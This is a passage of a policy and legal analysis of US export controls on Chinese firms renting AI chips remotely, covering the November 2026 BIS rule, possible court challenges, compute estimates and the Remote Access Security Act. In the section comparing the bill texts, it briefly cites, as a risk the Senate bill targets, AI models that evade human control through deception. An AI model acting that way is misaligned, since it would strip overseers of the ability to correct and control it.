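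Judges generally give little weight to bills that have not become law. Members may vote for a bill because they think existing law lacks a power, because they want to confirm a power it already grants, or because they want to be seen acting on China. A vote in one chamber does not establish the view of Congress as a whole, and McCormick's opinion in this Congress is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 2018. The Supreme Court has given unenacted bills more weight in major questions cases, including *West Virginia*, where it noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to adopt similar programmes. That reasoning does not fully apply here because Congress has not rejected RASA.

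RASA's scope also limits the inference drawn from it. The bill would let BIS control remote access itself, including access to servers in Virginia, which may not involve an export and cannot involve an in-country transfer. Congress would therefore have good reason to debate the bill even if every part of the November rule were valid. The debate counts heavily against any claim that logging in to a server is already an export. It counts somewhat against treating a new tenant as an in-country transfer, since McCormick was describing much the same business. It has almost no bearing on whether BIS can refuse to allow exports of new servers to Tokyo.

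### Chips that were already in use

BIS's legal position is weakest for data centres that already had large Chinese customers on 19 November 2026. Their operators must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". How well this requirement would stand up in court depends on what BIS does to an operator that misses the deadline.

If BIS only refuses to let the operator have more chips, it is probably acting lawfully. A regulation is not retroactive just because it upsets plans that people made under the old rules. A Malaysian company that built a data hall for Chinese tenants may lose a lot of money, but it has no right to future American exports. Under the strongest part of the rule, BIS can refuse new shipments because of the operator's customers. It can also use the Entity List without proving a violation.

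A fine for continuing the service would be much harder to defend, because an operator that keeps serving the same customer has not obviously changed the chips' end use or end user since the rule took effect. BIS might cite a renewed contract or a new project as such a change, but liability would then depend on details that have little to do with the security risk.

To penalize operators for rentals made before the rule, BIS would have to argue that those rentals broke the rules in force at the time. The Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that an agency cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly allowed it, and ECRA has no such provision.

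Morrison Foerster call the rule's assertions about the legal status of these earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and advise operators to assess their enforcement risk. BIS's most obvious argument that the rentals were illegal starts from the headquarters requirement of November 2023, which required exporters and operators to have a licence to transfer advanced chips to a company headquartered in China. If Eastlake became the end user of the Malaysian chips when it rented them, the operator arguably made such a transfer without the required licence.

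That argument has a serious problem, because the 2023 requirement has no minimum volume. On this reading, an operator would have needed a licence to rent Eastlake a single H100. BIS would have had little reason to write section 744.24 or to set a threshold of about 758 H100s. It would also have made little sense to give existing operators 90 days to apply for permission to continue a business that had been illegal since 2023. The new rule is therefore good evidence that BIS did not previously read the law this way.

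Operators could also argue that they did not have fair notice. Constitutional due process requires the government to give fair notice of what the law forbids before it punishes someone. In 1995, the D.C. Circuit applied that principle to cancel a fine the Environmental Protection Agency had imposed on General Electric, because the company could not have worked out from the agency's regulations how the agency interpreted them. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a new Labor Department interpretation that would have exposed drug companies to large liabilities for a pay practice the department had left alone for decades.

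Cloud operators have a better argument than either company had, because BIS told providers in writing that their service was not subject to the EAR, rather than just staying silent. Freshfields describes a business model that developed while remote access was generally uncontrolled.

The defence has limits, because BIS confined each letter to the facts it had been given and publicly warned in May 2025 that some training for Chinese companies might need a licence. An operator that rented chips to an online retailer could probably claim surprise, but not one that knew its customer was building a model for a military intelligence service.

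### Were the earlier exports lawful?

Some of the chips in these data centres have a separate problem. A supplier that sent H100s to Malaysia without a licence in late 2025 relied on a May 2025 press release, in which BIS promised not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, rather than on the written regulation.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added to the confusion by concluding that the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act (GAO 2026). Agencies must send rules covered by that Act to Congress before they take effect. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that companies had arguably relied on the press release, but that BIS has five years to pursue a violation. It also pointed to General Prohibition 10, the EAR's ban on dealing in items involved in a known violation. A supplier's mistake could bring an operator under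 that prohibition.

BIS has partly reassured operators. Its May 2026 guidance did not require data centres to stop using such chips (Hogan Lovells, 2026). In the November rule, BIS also said that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", which would make a sudden prosecution under the Diffusion Rule look unfair.

Still, a promise not to enforce a rule gives less protection than a statement that the rule does not apply. Courts have thrown out convictions where officials had told the defendants that their conduct was legal. BIS came close to telling cloud providers that in the 2009 letter, but in the 2025 press release it said only what it planned to do. A company that relied on the press release would have a strong case for leniency, and perhaps a defence, but it would be less secure than a provider whose business matched the 2009 letter.

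### Which arguments a court would hear

ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) removes some of the most promising ways to attack the rule. Without it, a company could argue that BIS put the rule into effect before taking comments and did not properly explain its change of position. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court required agencies to acknowledge a change of policy and give good reasons for it, with a fuller explanation if people have relied on the old policy. Calling the rule a "logical extension" does not obviously meet that standard, given how many data centres were built on the old understanding. But a company probably cannot overturn a rule made under ECRA on this ground. It can only use the poor explanation to argue that BIS's new interpretation deserves little weight or that operators lacked fair notice.

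| Argument | Can a court hear it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| BIS should have taken comments first | Probably not | ECRA's exemption covers rulemaking procedure |
| BIS did not explain its change of position | Probably not as a separate claim | The duty to explain comes mainly from the APA |
| BIS exceeded its powers under ECRA | Yes | The excess must be plain |
| A penalty would violate due process | Yes | Some foreign companies may have no constitutional rights to assert |
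| The rule is invalid, as a defence to criminal charges | Probably | Somebody has to risk prosecution |

An ultra vires claim is a company's main way to stop the rule in advance, but it is hard to win. The company has to show that BIS plainly exceeded its authority and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. The D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court have compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

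FedEx failed to meet this demanding standard when it argued that BIS could not hold a carrier liable for helping with an illegal export unless the carrier knew about the violation. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in 2022 without having to find that BIS's interpretation was the best one. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, points out that the plaintiffs in the two earlier challenges to BIS's authority could not identify a specific command that the agency had violated. She argues that the government's demand for a share of Nvidia's China revenue is different because Congress expressly prohibited fees in connection with export licence applications.

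A company challenging the November rule has no comparable prohibition to cite. Congress limited BIS to three kinds of event, but it never said that BIS may not regulate computing services or treat a new tenant as a new end user. The lack of such a prohibition matters most for the in-country transfer theory. Under *Loper Bright*, a court that found BIS's reading slightly worse than the alternative would reject it, but in an ultra vires case the same court could let it stand because the error was not plain enough. A challenger would answer that the Supreme Court directly decided what IEEPA meant in the tariff case and would ask for the same treatment, but the precedents about BIS itself weigh against that argument.

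A criminal defendant would probably have an easier task. Someone charged with making an unlicensed in-country transfer could argue that the event was not a transfer. Prosecutors would then have to show that their reading of the statute is the better one, and courts resolve serious doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour. It is less clear how far a company could raise these points in court after an administrative fine, because Congress did not restore the APA's judicial review provisions for export penalties.

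Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule's text, which is unusual but unlikely to help a challenger much. A company could argue that Commerce never exercised its own judgment. However, Congress gave the basic power in ECRA to the President, who can ask both bodies for a draft, and Commerce then adopted and issued the rule.

A win by one operator might not help the others. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges generally cannot issue orders protecting people who are not parties to a case. It left open whether a court can set aside a whole regulation under the APA, but that remedy is probably unavailable against BIS. BIS could therefore keep applying the rule to other operators unless a higher court settled the question.

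### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the government's action caused and a ruling would remedy. Dong writes that in the dispute over Nvidia's revenue, competitors, customers, trade associations and even states that lose tax income could meet this test. The same test would probably give several groups standing to challenge the November rule, though some would have a much stronger case than others.

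Chip and server makers could claim lost sales as their injury. That injury would be less certain while supplies are short, because Nvidia might sell the chips to somebody else. California's claim to lost taxes would be weaker for the same reason. The chip and server makers also need BIS's approval for other sales, so they may not want to sue the agency. A trade association such as the Semiconductor Industry Association could sue on its members' behalf if at least one of them had standing.

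Overseas operators have the clearest injury, since they must turn away customers or apply for licences. An independent Malaysian company could argue that BIS exceeded its statutory powers or made an unlawfully retroactive rule. But the company might not be able to rely on the Constitution's guarantee of fair notice, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no constitutional rights. A company with property or a substantial business in the United States would have a stronger constitutional claim.

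Eastlake could claim an injury as a customer. Dong thinks Chinese buyers would be very unlikely to challenge the charge on H200 sales, because they would rather pay it and get the chips. Under the November rule, a customer might get nothing, so it would have more reason to sue, but it would also have to explain its business to an American court.

The best plaintiff would probably be an American cloud company that already has chips in Malaysia or Japan and wants to sign a large Chinese customer. It would have constitutional rights, a definite loss and a direct interest in the in-country transfer theory. Dong notes that one large Chinese customer, TikTok's owner ByteDance, runs models on Amazon's cloud and trains them on Oracle's in the United States. The November rule does not cover the American servers, but similar rentals abroad could exceed the threshold.

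It is unclear whether anyone had sued over the rule by early December 2026. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider raising concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations, and in public comments. An operator may also prefer to apply for a licence before suing, particularly since BIS has not adopted a presumption of denial. An operator that receives a licence has much less reason to sue, so BIS could keep its interpretation of "in-country transfer" out of court for years by licensing the companies most able to challenge it.

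## Which remote uses can BIS still not reach or detect?

Even if the November 2026 rule survives every challenge, it will not cover some rentals. Eastlake, the invented Shanghai company, can still rent 500 servers in Virginia without anyone needing a licence for the chips. Other rentals clearly need a licence, but BIS may never learn about them. BIS cannot fill most of the gaps in the law by itself, and it struggles to detect these rentals mainly because it lacks information.

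### Chips that never leave the United States

When servers stay in Virginia, there is no export, reexport or in-country transfer for BIS to license, and BIS wrote its new rule only for "overseas data centers".

Eastlake could even own the chips, because the headquarters requirement for Chinese companies applies only outside the United States. Its American subsidiary could buy the servers, install them in Virginia and let engineers in Shanghai use them. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Putting Eastlake on the Entity List would not stop its remote use, because a remote customer receives no item.

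BIS can still use section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts US persons' support for weapons projects and certain foreign military-intelligence services, because that section does not depend on an export. The American cloud company is a US person, and so is a subsidiary that Eastlake forms under American law. If either knew that a model in training was for a Chinese military-intelligence service, it would need a licence to provide the computing power. BIS could also notify the company that a particular customer presented this risk, which would make it hard for the company to claim it did not know. But the companion rule, section 744.22, would not cover the Virginia servers, because it requires an export or transfer.

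These catch-all rules don't cover ordinary commercial work, and they depend on what the provider knows. Cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or share what they find with the government, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) by the think tank CNAS. CNAS expects providers to collect some information about their largest customers.

Blocking Chinese companies from using chips in third countries, but not in the United States, could lead more of them to use American data centers, as Tan warned six months before the rule. He thinks they have probably preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil. A company that loses its servers in Malaysia may now decide to accept American surveillance.

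### Small rentals and customers from elsewhere

A Chinese company can still rent up to 757 H100s from a data centre abroad without a licence under section 744.24. If ten unrelated operators each rented 700 H100s to Eastlake, it would have 7,000 in total, and BIS would probably not treat the operators' separate networks as linked data centres.

Those 7,000 chips would be much less useful for training a large model when split across ten sites than in one building, because chips have to exchange results constantly during training. Answering users' questions with a finished model is far easier to divide among sites. Tan notes that developers can also split a large training run between clusters to hide its size. If Eastlake connected the ten sites itself, BIS could argue that they had become linked, but no single operator would see the whole system.

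The rule also depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A Singaporean start-up with Chinese founders but no Chinese parent can rent any number of chips in Tokyo. If the start-up is secretly working for Eastlake, the operator is providing computing power "for" a Chinese company and needs a licence if it knows this. But if the start-up trains a model for itself and publishes the weights, Eastlake can download them.

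### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Researchers usually express these estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. A newer chip counts as more than one H100.

IAPS cites a figure of 670,000 H100-equivalents, which it says would increase China's access to advanced computing power by about 60 per cent. This figure is the lower end of a very wide range in King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* King reached it by adding up rentals reported by journalists and analysts. This method misses unreported deals, but it can also count planned capacity that never comes into use.

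For the upper end, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main American chip suppliers had sold since 2022. She removed sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services, which left about 16 million. Subtracting the computing power used by the leading American AI laboratories left about 11 million, and further adjustments brought the total to about 9 million. That total is what anyone could rent, so it is a poor guide to how much Chinese companies use. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000 if the press reports are accurate, but says nobody outside the cloud companies knows.

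| Estimate | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|
| King, lower end | 670,000 H100-equivalents | Adds up reported rentals |
| King, upper end | About 9 million H100-equivalents | Subtracts known uses from chip sales |
| ChinaTalk, as cited by King | About 1 million H100-equivalents | Simulates many combinations of uncertain inputs |
| Institute for Progress | About 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 2.8 million by the end of 2027 | Forecasts remote access alongside China's own production, legal imports and smuggling |

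ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports the last estimate, which comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Three of the four figures are fairly close together, but this is weaker evidence that they are accurate than it seems, because the researchers probably relied on many of the same press reports and sales data.

King and the Institute for Progress disagree more about how much computing power China has in total. King's 60 per cent implies that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own. The Institute puts the total for 2026 at 4.6 million including rentals, which implies about 3.6 million without them. By the Institute's numbers, renting adds only about 28 per cent. Part of the difference may be that one estimate counts recent purchases and the other counts everything installed.

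ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip China had obtained by any route. In a companion article, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train and run their models. He arrived at almost the same total, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, without having seen the other result. He admits that his method involves a lot of guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

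The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimated in December 2026 that about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American chips comes from data centres in the United States (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). This is the best available figure. ByteDance accounts for most of that access, and the group expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of the year, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

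Even 10,000 B200s in one foreign data centre would be about 30 times the November rule's threshold. The central figure also fits the other estimates reasonably well. If 60,000 chips were the full 13 per cent, China's total remote access would be about 460,000 Blackwells, or just over one million H100-equivalents at the B200's TPP.

The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese investment in American data-centre computing to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026, according to Rogelberg. That suggests a much larger market than the estimate of 60,000 chips, which would cost only about $3 billion at around $400,000 per eight-chip server. Buildings, power and long contracts might explain some of the difference, but one of the estimates may be wrong.

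It is also unclear how much of ByteDance's American computing power goes to developing AI in China. ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's American business, so some of that computing power may be serving TikTok's users.

### Finding out who uses the machines

A large data centre may involve a company that owns the building, a tenant that owns the chips, a reseller and a customer whose parent company is in another country. Each company may know only the next one in the chain. The chip seller might receive an order from a Singaporean operator without learning that a Shanghai company will use most of the servers.

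ByteDance's rental of chips in Norway shows how little outsiders may see of remote use. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal between Nscale, a British cloud company, and Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance. Spring provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Yet Nscale did not directly mention ByteDance in its filings for an American stock market listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

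The case does not show that Nscale was deceived or broke the rules in force at the time. A company that depends so heavily on one customer would normally know who owns that customer, but it also has a strong financial reason not to look for grounds to turn the customer away. More than 2,000 B200s is about six times the new threshold, so Nscale will need a licence to keep providing them after 17 February 2027.

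BIS has to rely heavily on operators' own records for the ownership checks it now expects. A company register may show the owner of a Singaporean customer without showing who controls that owner. Tan mentions shell companies that conceal ownership and virtual private networks that hide a user's location. A login from Singapore is therefore weak evidence of who is using the chips, and so is a login from Shanghai, since an employee of a Japanese company might be travelling there.

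Contracts, invoices and machine allocation records are usually more informative than network addresses, because a customer renting thousands of chips has to pay for them and arrange access. An operator in Kuala Lumpur could be legally required to have a licence and still refuse to show BIS these records. BIS could respond by restricting future supplies, but it would first need a reason to suspect the operator.

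Checking hardware exports already stretches BIS, according to Government Accountability Office assessments that Tan cites. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was still working out in August 2026 how Chinese AI companies rented chips overseas. The review followed the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Trade statistics can help BIS find smuggled chips but are little use for finding remote users. Nanos and colleagues point out that China reports importing 75 times more server equipment from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so Taiwanese servers that reach China through Malaysia appear only in the Chinese figures. The category includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues infer from the high prices that many contain AI chips. If the servers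 stayed in Malaysia and Eastlake rented them, Chinese customs would have no import to record.

BIS may be able to discourage rentals without detecting every one. After the new rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects, according to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite. Suppliers and lenders have much to lose if an operator is added to the Entity List. Their caution will help less with an operator that already has its chips and doesn't need another loan.

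### What the Megaspeed case leaves unproved

Megaspeed is the Nvidia customer over which Bessent confronted Lutnick. According to Tom's Hardware, it dates from 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road set up a business in Singapore with financial backing from the Chinese government. Megaspeed is accused of both smuggling chips into China and giving Chinese customers remote access to chips elsewhere, which are very different under export law.

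| If this is true of Megaspeed | Was it a violation? |
|---|---|
| It sent restricted chips to China without a licence | Yes |
| Its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China when it received chips after 17 November 2023 | Probably, if nobody had a licence, even if the chips stayed in Malaysia |
| It had no Chinese parent and rented lawfully acquired chips to Chinese companies for commercial work before November 2026 | Probably not |

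The public evidence on Megaspeed is strongest on the size of its purchases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit group that investigates illicit networks, cites $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware imports between 2022 and 2025, but says only that the people behind the company "may have ties" to China. Rogelberg gives a larger figure, at least $7.5 billion, for the chips Megaspeed is suspected of funnelling, though this has not been proven.

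C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The group says this almost certainly understates the trade because it had only six months of government records. The shipments are good evidence of diversion through the region, but they do not show what Megaspeed did with billions of dollars of chips.

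BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, though the listing does not itself prove smuggling. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites earlier press reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the department delayed the listing for months. If those reports are accurate, BIS had reason to suspect Megaspeed well before it acted, so better detection would not have been enough.

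Megaspeed became much better known that month because of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with one of its former executives. The relationship raised questions about Nvidia's influence on officials, but it does not show where the chips went.

### Should the government allow some rentals?

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, and called remote access "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. Nvidia had made a similar argument in March about Aolani Cloud, which leases H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance. A spokesman said the rules allowed clouds outside controlled countries "by design", according to The Decoder.

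Huang was broadly right about the earlier policy, since BIS had told cloud providers for years that their services were not subject to its rules. But his comparison also helps his opponents, because if using a chip remotely is much the same as owning it, the government has little reason to permit remote use while forbidding ownership.

There are better arguments for leaving some access open. Rentals bring money to American chipmakers and cloud companies, and a Chinese developer that relies on Nvidia chips has less reason to adapt its software to Chinese ones. The government can also cut off access later. Tan argues that it can use the threat of a cutoff effectively only once, because Chinese companies would then speed up efforts to replace American technology. China could also retaliate against new restrictions. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 after the United States extended export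 controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

Another possible benefit of renting chips to Chinese developers is that US intelligence agencies might learn what they are building, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. This is a reason to prefer rentals from American companies, particularly in the United States. It is a much weaker reason to allow rentals from an independent Malaysian operator, because American agencies cannot demand its records as easily. The benefit would also be smaller if Chinese companies kept their most sensitive work off servers they expect the US government to monitor.

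Supporters of tighter controls worry most about military and intelligence uses of AI. According to Tan, at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services. Supporters also object that American chips help Chinese companies compete with American AI developers. Some think the next few years matter most because AI may soon do much of the work of building better AI, which could turn a temporary lead in computing power into a lasting one.

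Rhodium Group modelled two policies. In one, the government lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers. In the other, it strictly controls remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws licences to sell H200s in China. The table gives American computing power in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use.

| Policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
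|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Huang and others who favour access argue that strict controls would make Chinese chip production grow faster. If they are completely right, and production would grow slowly with access and quickly under strict controls, the American lead in 2030 would be five times under either policy. If controls have a smaller effect on Chinese production, the lead is larger under strict controls. Restriction is therefore the better policy in this model if only the size of the lead matters, but the model leaves out the harm from retaliation and the value of any intelligence. It also combines three measures, so it does not show the effect of rental controls alone.

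A large lead in computing power may also produce only a short lead in AI models. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The institute attributes this partly to distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. It still recommends tighter limits on remote access, and developers that rely on distillation also need chips.

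Rhodium Group thinks unregulated remote access must end under either policy. Even a government that wanted to earn money and gather intelligence from Chinese customers would need to know who they were and be able to refuse some of them. BIS can now impose such terms on large rentals abroad, but it would need new authority from Congress to impose them on most rentals in the United States.

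## What would the Remote Access Security Act change?

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would let BIS control remote use of a chip, even if no one exports or transfers it. The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside export, reexport and in-country transfer. BIS could then require a licence before Eastlake, the invented Shanghai company, used servers in Virginia. RASA would not ban such rentals by itself. BIS would first have to find a serious risk and issue a rule, and the bill does not require it to do either.

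### How the bill would work

The House and Senate have different versions of RASA, but both define remote access and add the term to the sections of ECRA that give BIS its powers. BIS could then require licences for remote access, attach conditions to those licences, and tell a cloud company in an is-informed letter that it needs one. It could also apply the Entity List to remote use, which a listing does not normally prevent today.

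Breaking a remote access rule would carry the same penalties as an illegal export. BIS could also bar offenders from using items remotely or giving others access to them. It could bring cases against foreign companies as well as American ones, as Baker McKenzie points out in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

Neither version changes ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. BIS could therefore put a rule on cloud services into force before taking public comments, as it did in November 2026.

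### From 2024 to the Senate committee

The House first passed a version of RASA in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to none that month, according to Latham & Watkins. The full House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. No one spoke against it in the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

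Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, first offered their version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in 2025. They introduced it as a separate bill on 17 December. At the end of July 2026, Freshfields said RASA was awaiting a Senate vote and might pass as part of the next defence bill. There was no sign of a Senate vote by early December.

The November rule may not have ended Congress's interest. Representative John Moolenaar, an original cosponsor of the House bill, called the rule "an important step" in a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but did not say whether he thought RASA was still necessary.

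### The two texts

The House and Senate versions differ greatly, and the two chambers would have to agree on one text before sending it to the President. The Senate version appears in the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Any item subject to US jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Foreign persons | Any | Governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea; entities located or headquartered there, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there; persons under those governments' jurisdiction |
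| Where the user is | Anywhere other than the item's location | Outside the United States, and not at the item's location |
| Services | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS), as NIST defines it |
| State of mind | "Purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent" | None stated |
| Risk finding | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" through software |
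| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The House text covers far more than AI chips, including ordinary office computers. It is broader than the 2024 version, which covered only items on the Commerce Control List, according to the U.S. Congress text.

The Senate text and the November rule each cover some companies that the other does not. The rule applies to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a Group D:5 country, while the Senate text also covers any entity "located" in one of its four countries. The Senate text would therefore cover the Shanghai subsidiary of an American carmaker, which the rule would not. A Sudanese company would fall only under the rule, because Sudan is in Group D:5 but is not one of the Senate text's four countries.

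At least one cosponsor, Representative Baumgartner of Washington, seems to have confused the House and Senate versions. He told the House that RASA covered "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That phrase comes from the Senate bill, and his account closely follows a press release from Senator Dave McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House bill had no such limit, so some members may have voted for a broader power than they realised.

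The House wording on state of mind is hard to interpret. Grammatically, "negligent" describes the foreign customer's access, but a customer almost always knows it is using a remote computer. If the word describes the provider instead, it would protect a cloud company that took reasonable care and was deceived about its customer. That would be more lenient than the rule for shipments, under which BIS can fine even a careful exporter. Under the Senate text, BIS would have to decide whether to penalise providers that made an honest mistake. The House text also states that it does not lower the standard of proof for criminal intent.

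The required risk findings also differ. "Could pose" lets the Commerce Secretary act on a plausible danger, while "has demonstrated" suggests that somebody must already have used the item dangerously. The Senate bill's examples include training AI models that make weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to build, carry out automated cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. They also include offensive cyber tools and surveillance designed to undermine human rights.

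In both versions the finding concerns "the use of the item", so the Secretary could probably make one finding for all advanced AI chips rather than one for each customer. If each customer required its own finding, BIS would need evidence about Eastlake's work before it could ask Eastlake's provider to apply for a licence, which would defeat much of the purpose of licensing.

### Three cases

The table assumes that the customers are doing ordinary commercial work, and that BIS has made the necessary finding and issued a rule.

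| Case | Current law | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastlake's engineers in Shanghai use 500 rented servers in Virginia | No licence | BIS could require a licence | BIS could require a licence |
| Eastlake uses a managed training platform in Malaysia | The operator needs a licence above 12,000,000 TPP | BIS could require a licence for any amount | No new power |
| An engineer in Toronto uses an American AI model | Disputed | BIS could require a licence | No new power |

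The Virginia case is the simplest, because Eastlake is renting listed chips as infrastructure from outside the United States. But both texts have a gap if Eastlake's American subsidiary rents the servers and its staff log in from California. The House text would apply only to the subsidiary's foreign employees, because a company organised under American law is not a foreign person. The Senate text counts the subsidiary as a person of concern because of its parent, but excludes access from inside the United States. The subsidiary could then send the finished model to Shanghai, usually without a licence, since BIS removed model weights from the control list in November.

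In the Malaysian case, Eastlake uploads its data, chooses some settings, and leaves the provider to run the training job on the provider's servers, rather than renting individual machines. Under the NIST definitions this is normally platform as a service, which the Senate text leaves out. The November rule covers it, because it applies to "indirect" access and to computing "for" a Chinese company. But the rule applies only at about 758 H100s or more, and it would not apply if the same platform ran in Virginia.

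IAPS considers the omission of platform services the Senate bill's main defect, because a company could train the same model by choosing a platform service instead. It proposes adding these services to the definition, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. Under its proposal, the bill would still cover only items on the Commerce Control List.

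That change would close an obvious loophole, but the proposed wording might reach further than IAPS intends. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune the companies' models without seeing the weights. Because such a service "enables" a customer to fine-tune a model, BIS could claim authority over it, even though it has little to do with renting chips.

The engineer in Toronto is using a finished application, known as software as a service. The House text appears to cover her in two ways. She has remote access to the model, which is software or technology, and arguably to the advanced chips it runs on. If that text had been law, the Commerce Department could have imposed its June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models with much less legal doubt, provided it first made the risk finding. The Senate text would not have helped, because it excludes both her and the service.

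IAPS warns that Congress should set careful limits if it wants BIS to control access to AI models. It does not think the risk of overreach justifies excluding software services altogether. Congress could instead specify what BIS may and may not control, which would reduce the government's reliance on powers that do not fit AI models. This is a reasonable argument for a separate provision on models, but the House text would establish BIS's power without setting such limits on its use.

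### The case for the bill

Supporters mostly argue that the law should be consistent. If the government can stop Eastlake from buying a chip because of what Eastlake might compute, it should be able to stop Eastlake from renting one. Lawler told the House that export controls are "only as strong as the weakest link". His argument is persuasive for training AI models, where rented chips do much the same job as owned ones. It is weaker for the many items in the House text that pose no comparable danger when used remotely.

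They also cite actual rentals. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates pointed to Tencent's rental from a Japanese provider, Datasection, and to reports that the sanctioned Chinese company iFlytek had used banned chips through the cloud. Since November, a deal like Tencent's has needed a licence under the new rule, so it is no longer a good argument for new legislation. Rentals in the United States are a better one. CNAS cites Shenzhen University's use of Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services, which Reuters found in Chinese procurement documents, but does not say where the servers were.

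The letter also explains why supporters want to restrict commercial customers as well as military ones. It cites a Georgetown University study of thousands of the Chinese military's AI-related contracts, which found that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. A control limited to known military contractors would miss most of these companies. The figure does not show how many of them rented American chips, or whether they needed powerful chips.

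### Objections and replies

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents 80 technology companies, told congressional leaders that RASA could make American companies less competitive. ITI (2025) wanted a bill focused more narrowly on specific concerns, such as computing power, quantum information science and malicious cyber activity. It said McCormick and Wyden's amendment "incorporates some improvements" but still needed more precise limits.

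Supporters reply that RASA "does not create new export restrictions", in the words of the Americans for Responsible Innovation letter. This is correct, and the bill would not immediately impose licences on ordinary web services. The worry about discretion remains, however, because under the House text BIS would choose the items, the countries and the licence rules, and could change them without asking for comments first. A company planning a ten-year data-centre investment has to consider what a later administration might do with that power.

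The Senate text limits this discretion through its narrower definition and expiry date. It also requires the Commerce Department to publish a report within a year, after a public discussion with industry, and to keep Congress informed about how planned rules would affect American cloud companies. The House text requires BIS to consult two committees but states that the bureau does not need their approval.

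In *AI Export Controls*, the American Action Forum warns that broad controls would force universities to get licences for foreign students to use chips, AI models and cloud services. It was writing about the 2024 bill. No version of the bill requires these licences by itself, but the House text would allow such a requirement. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston who logs in to a computing cluster in another city is a foreign person using an item over a network. The Senate text excludes her while she is in the United States, but could cover her if she logs in from Beijing.

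Compliance would cost cloud companies money even if most of their customers never needed a licence. Crowell & Moring warn in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) that RASA could disrupt practices providers have built over nearly twenty years on the understanding that computing power is not an export. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects more "know your customer" checks.

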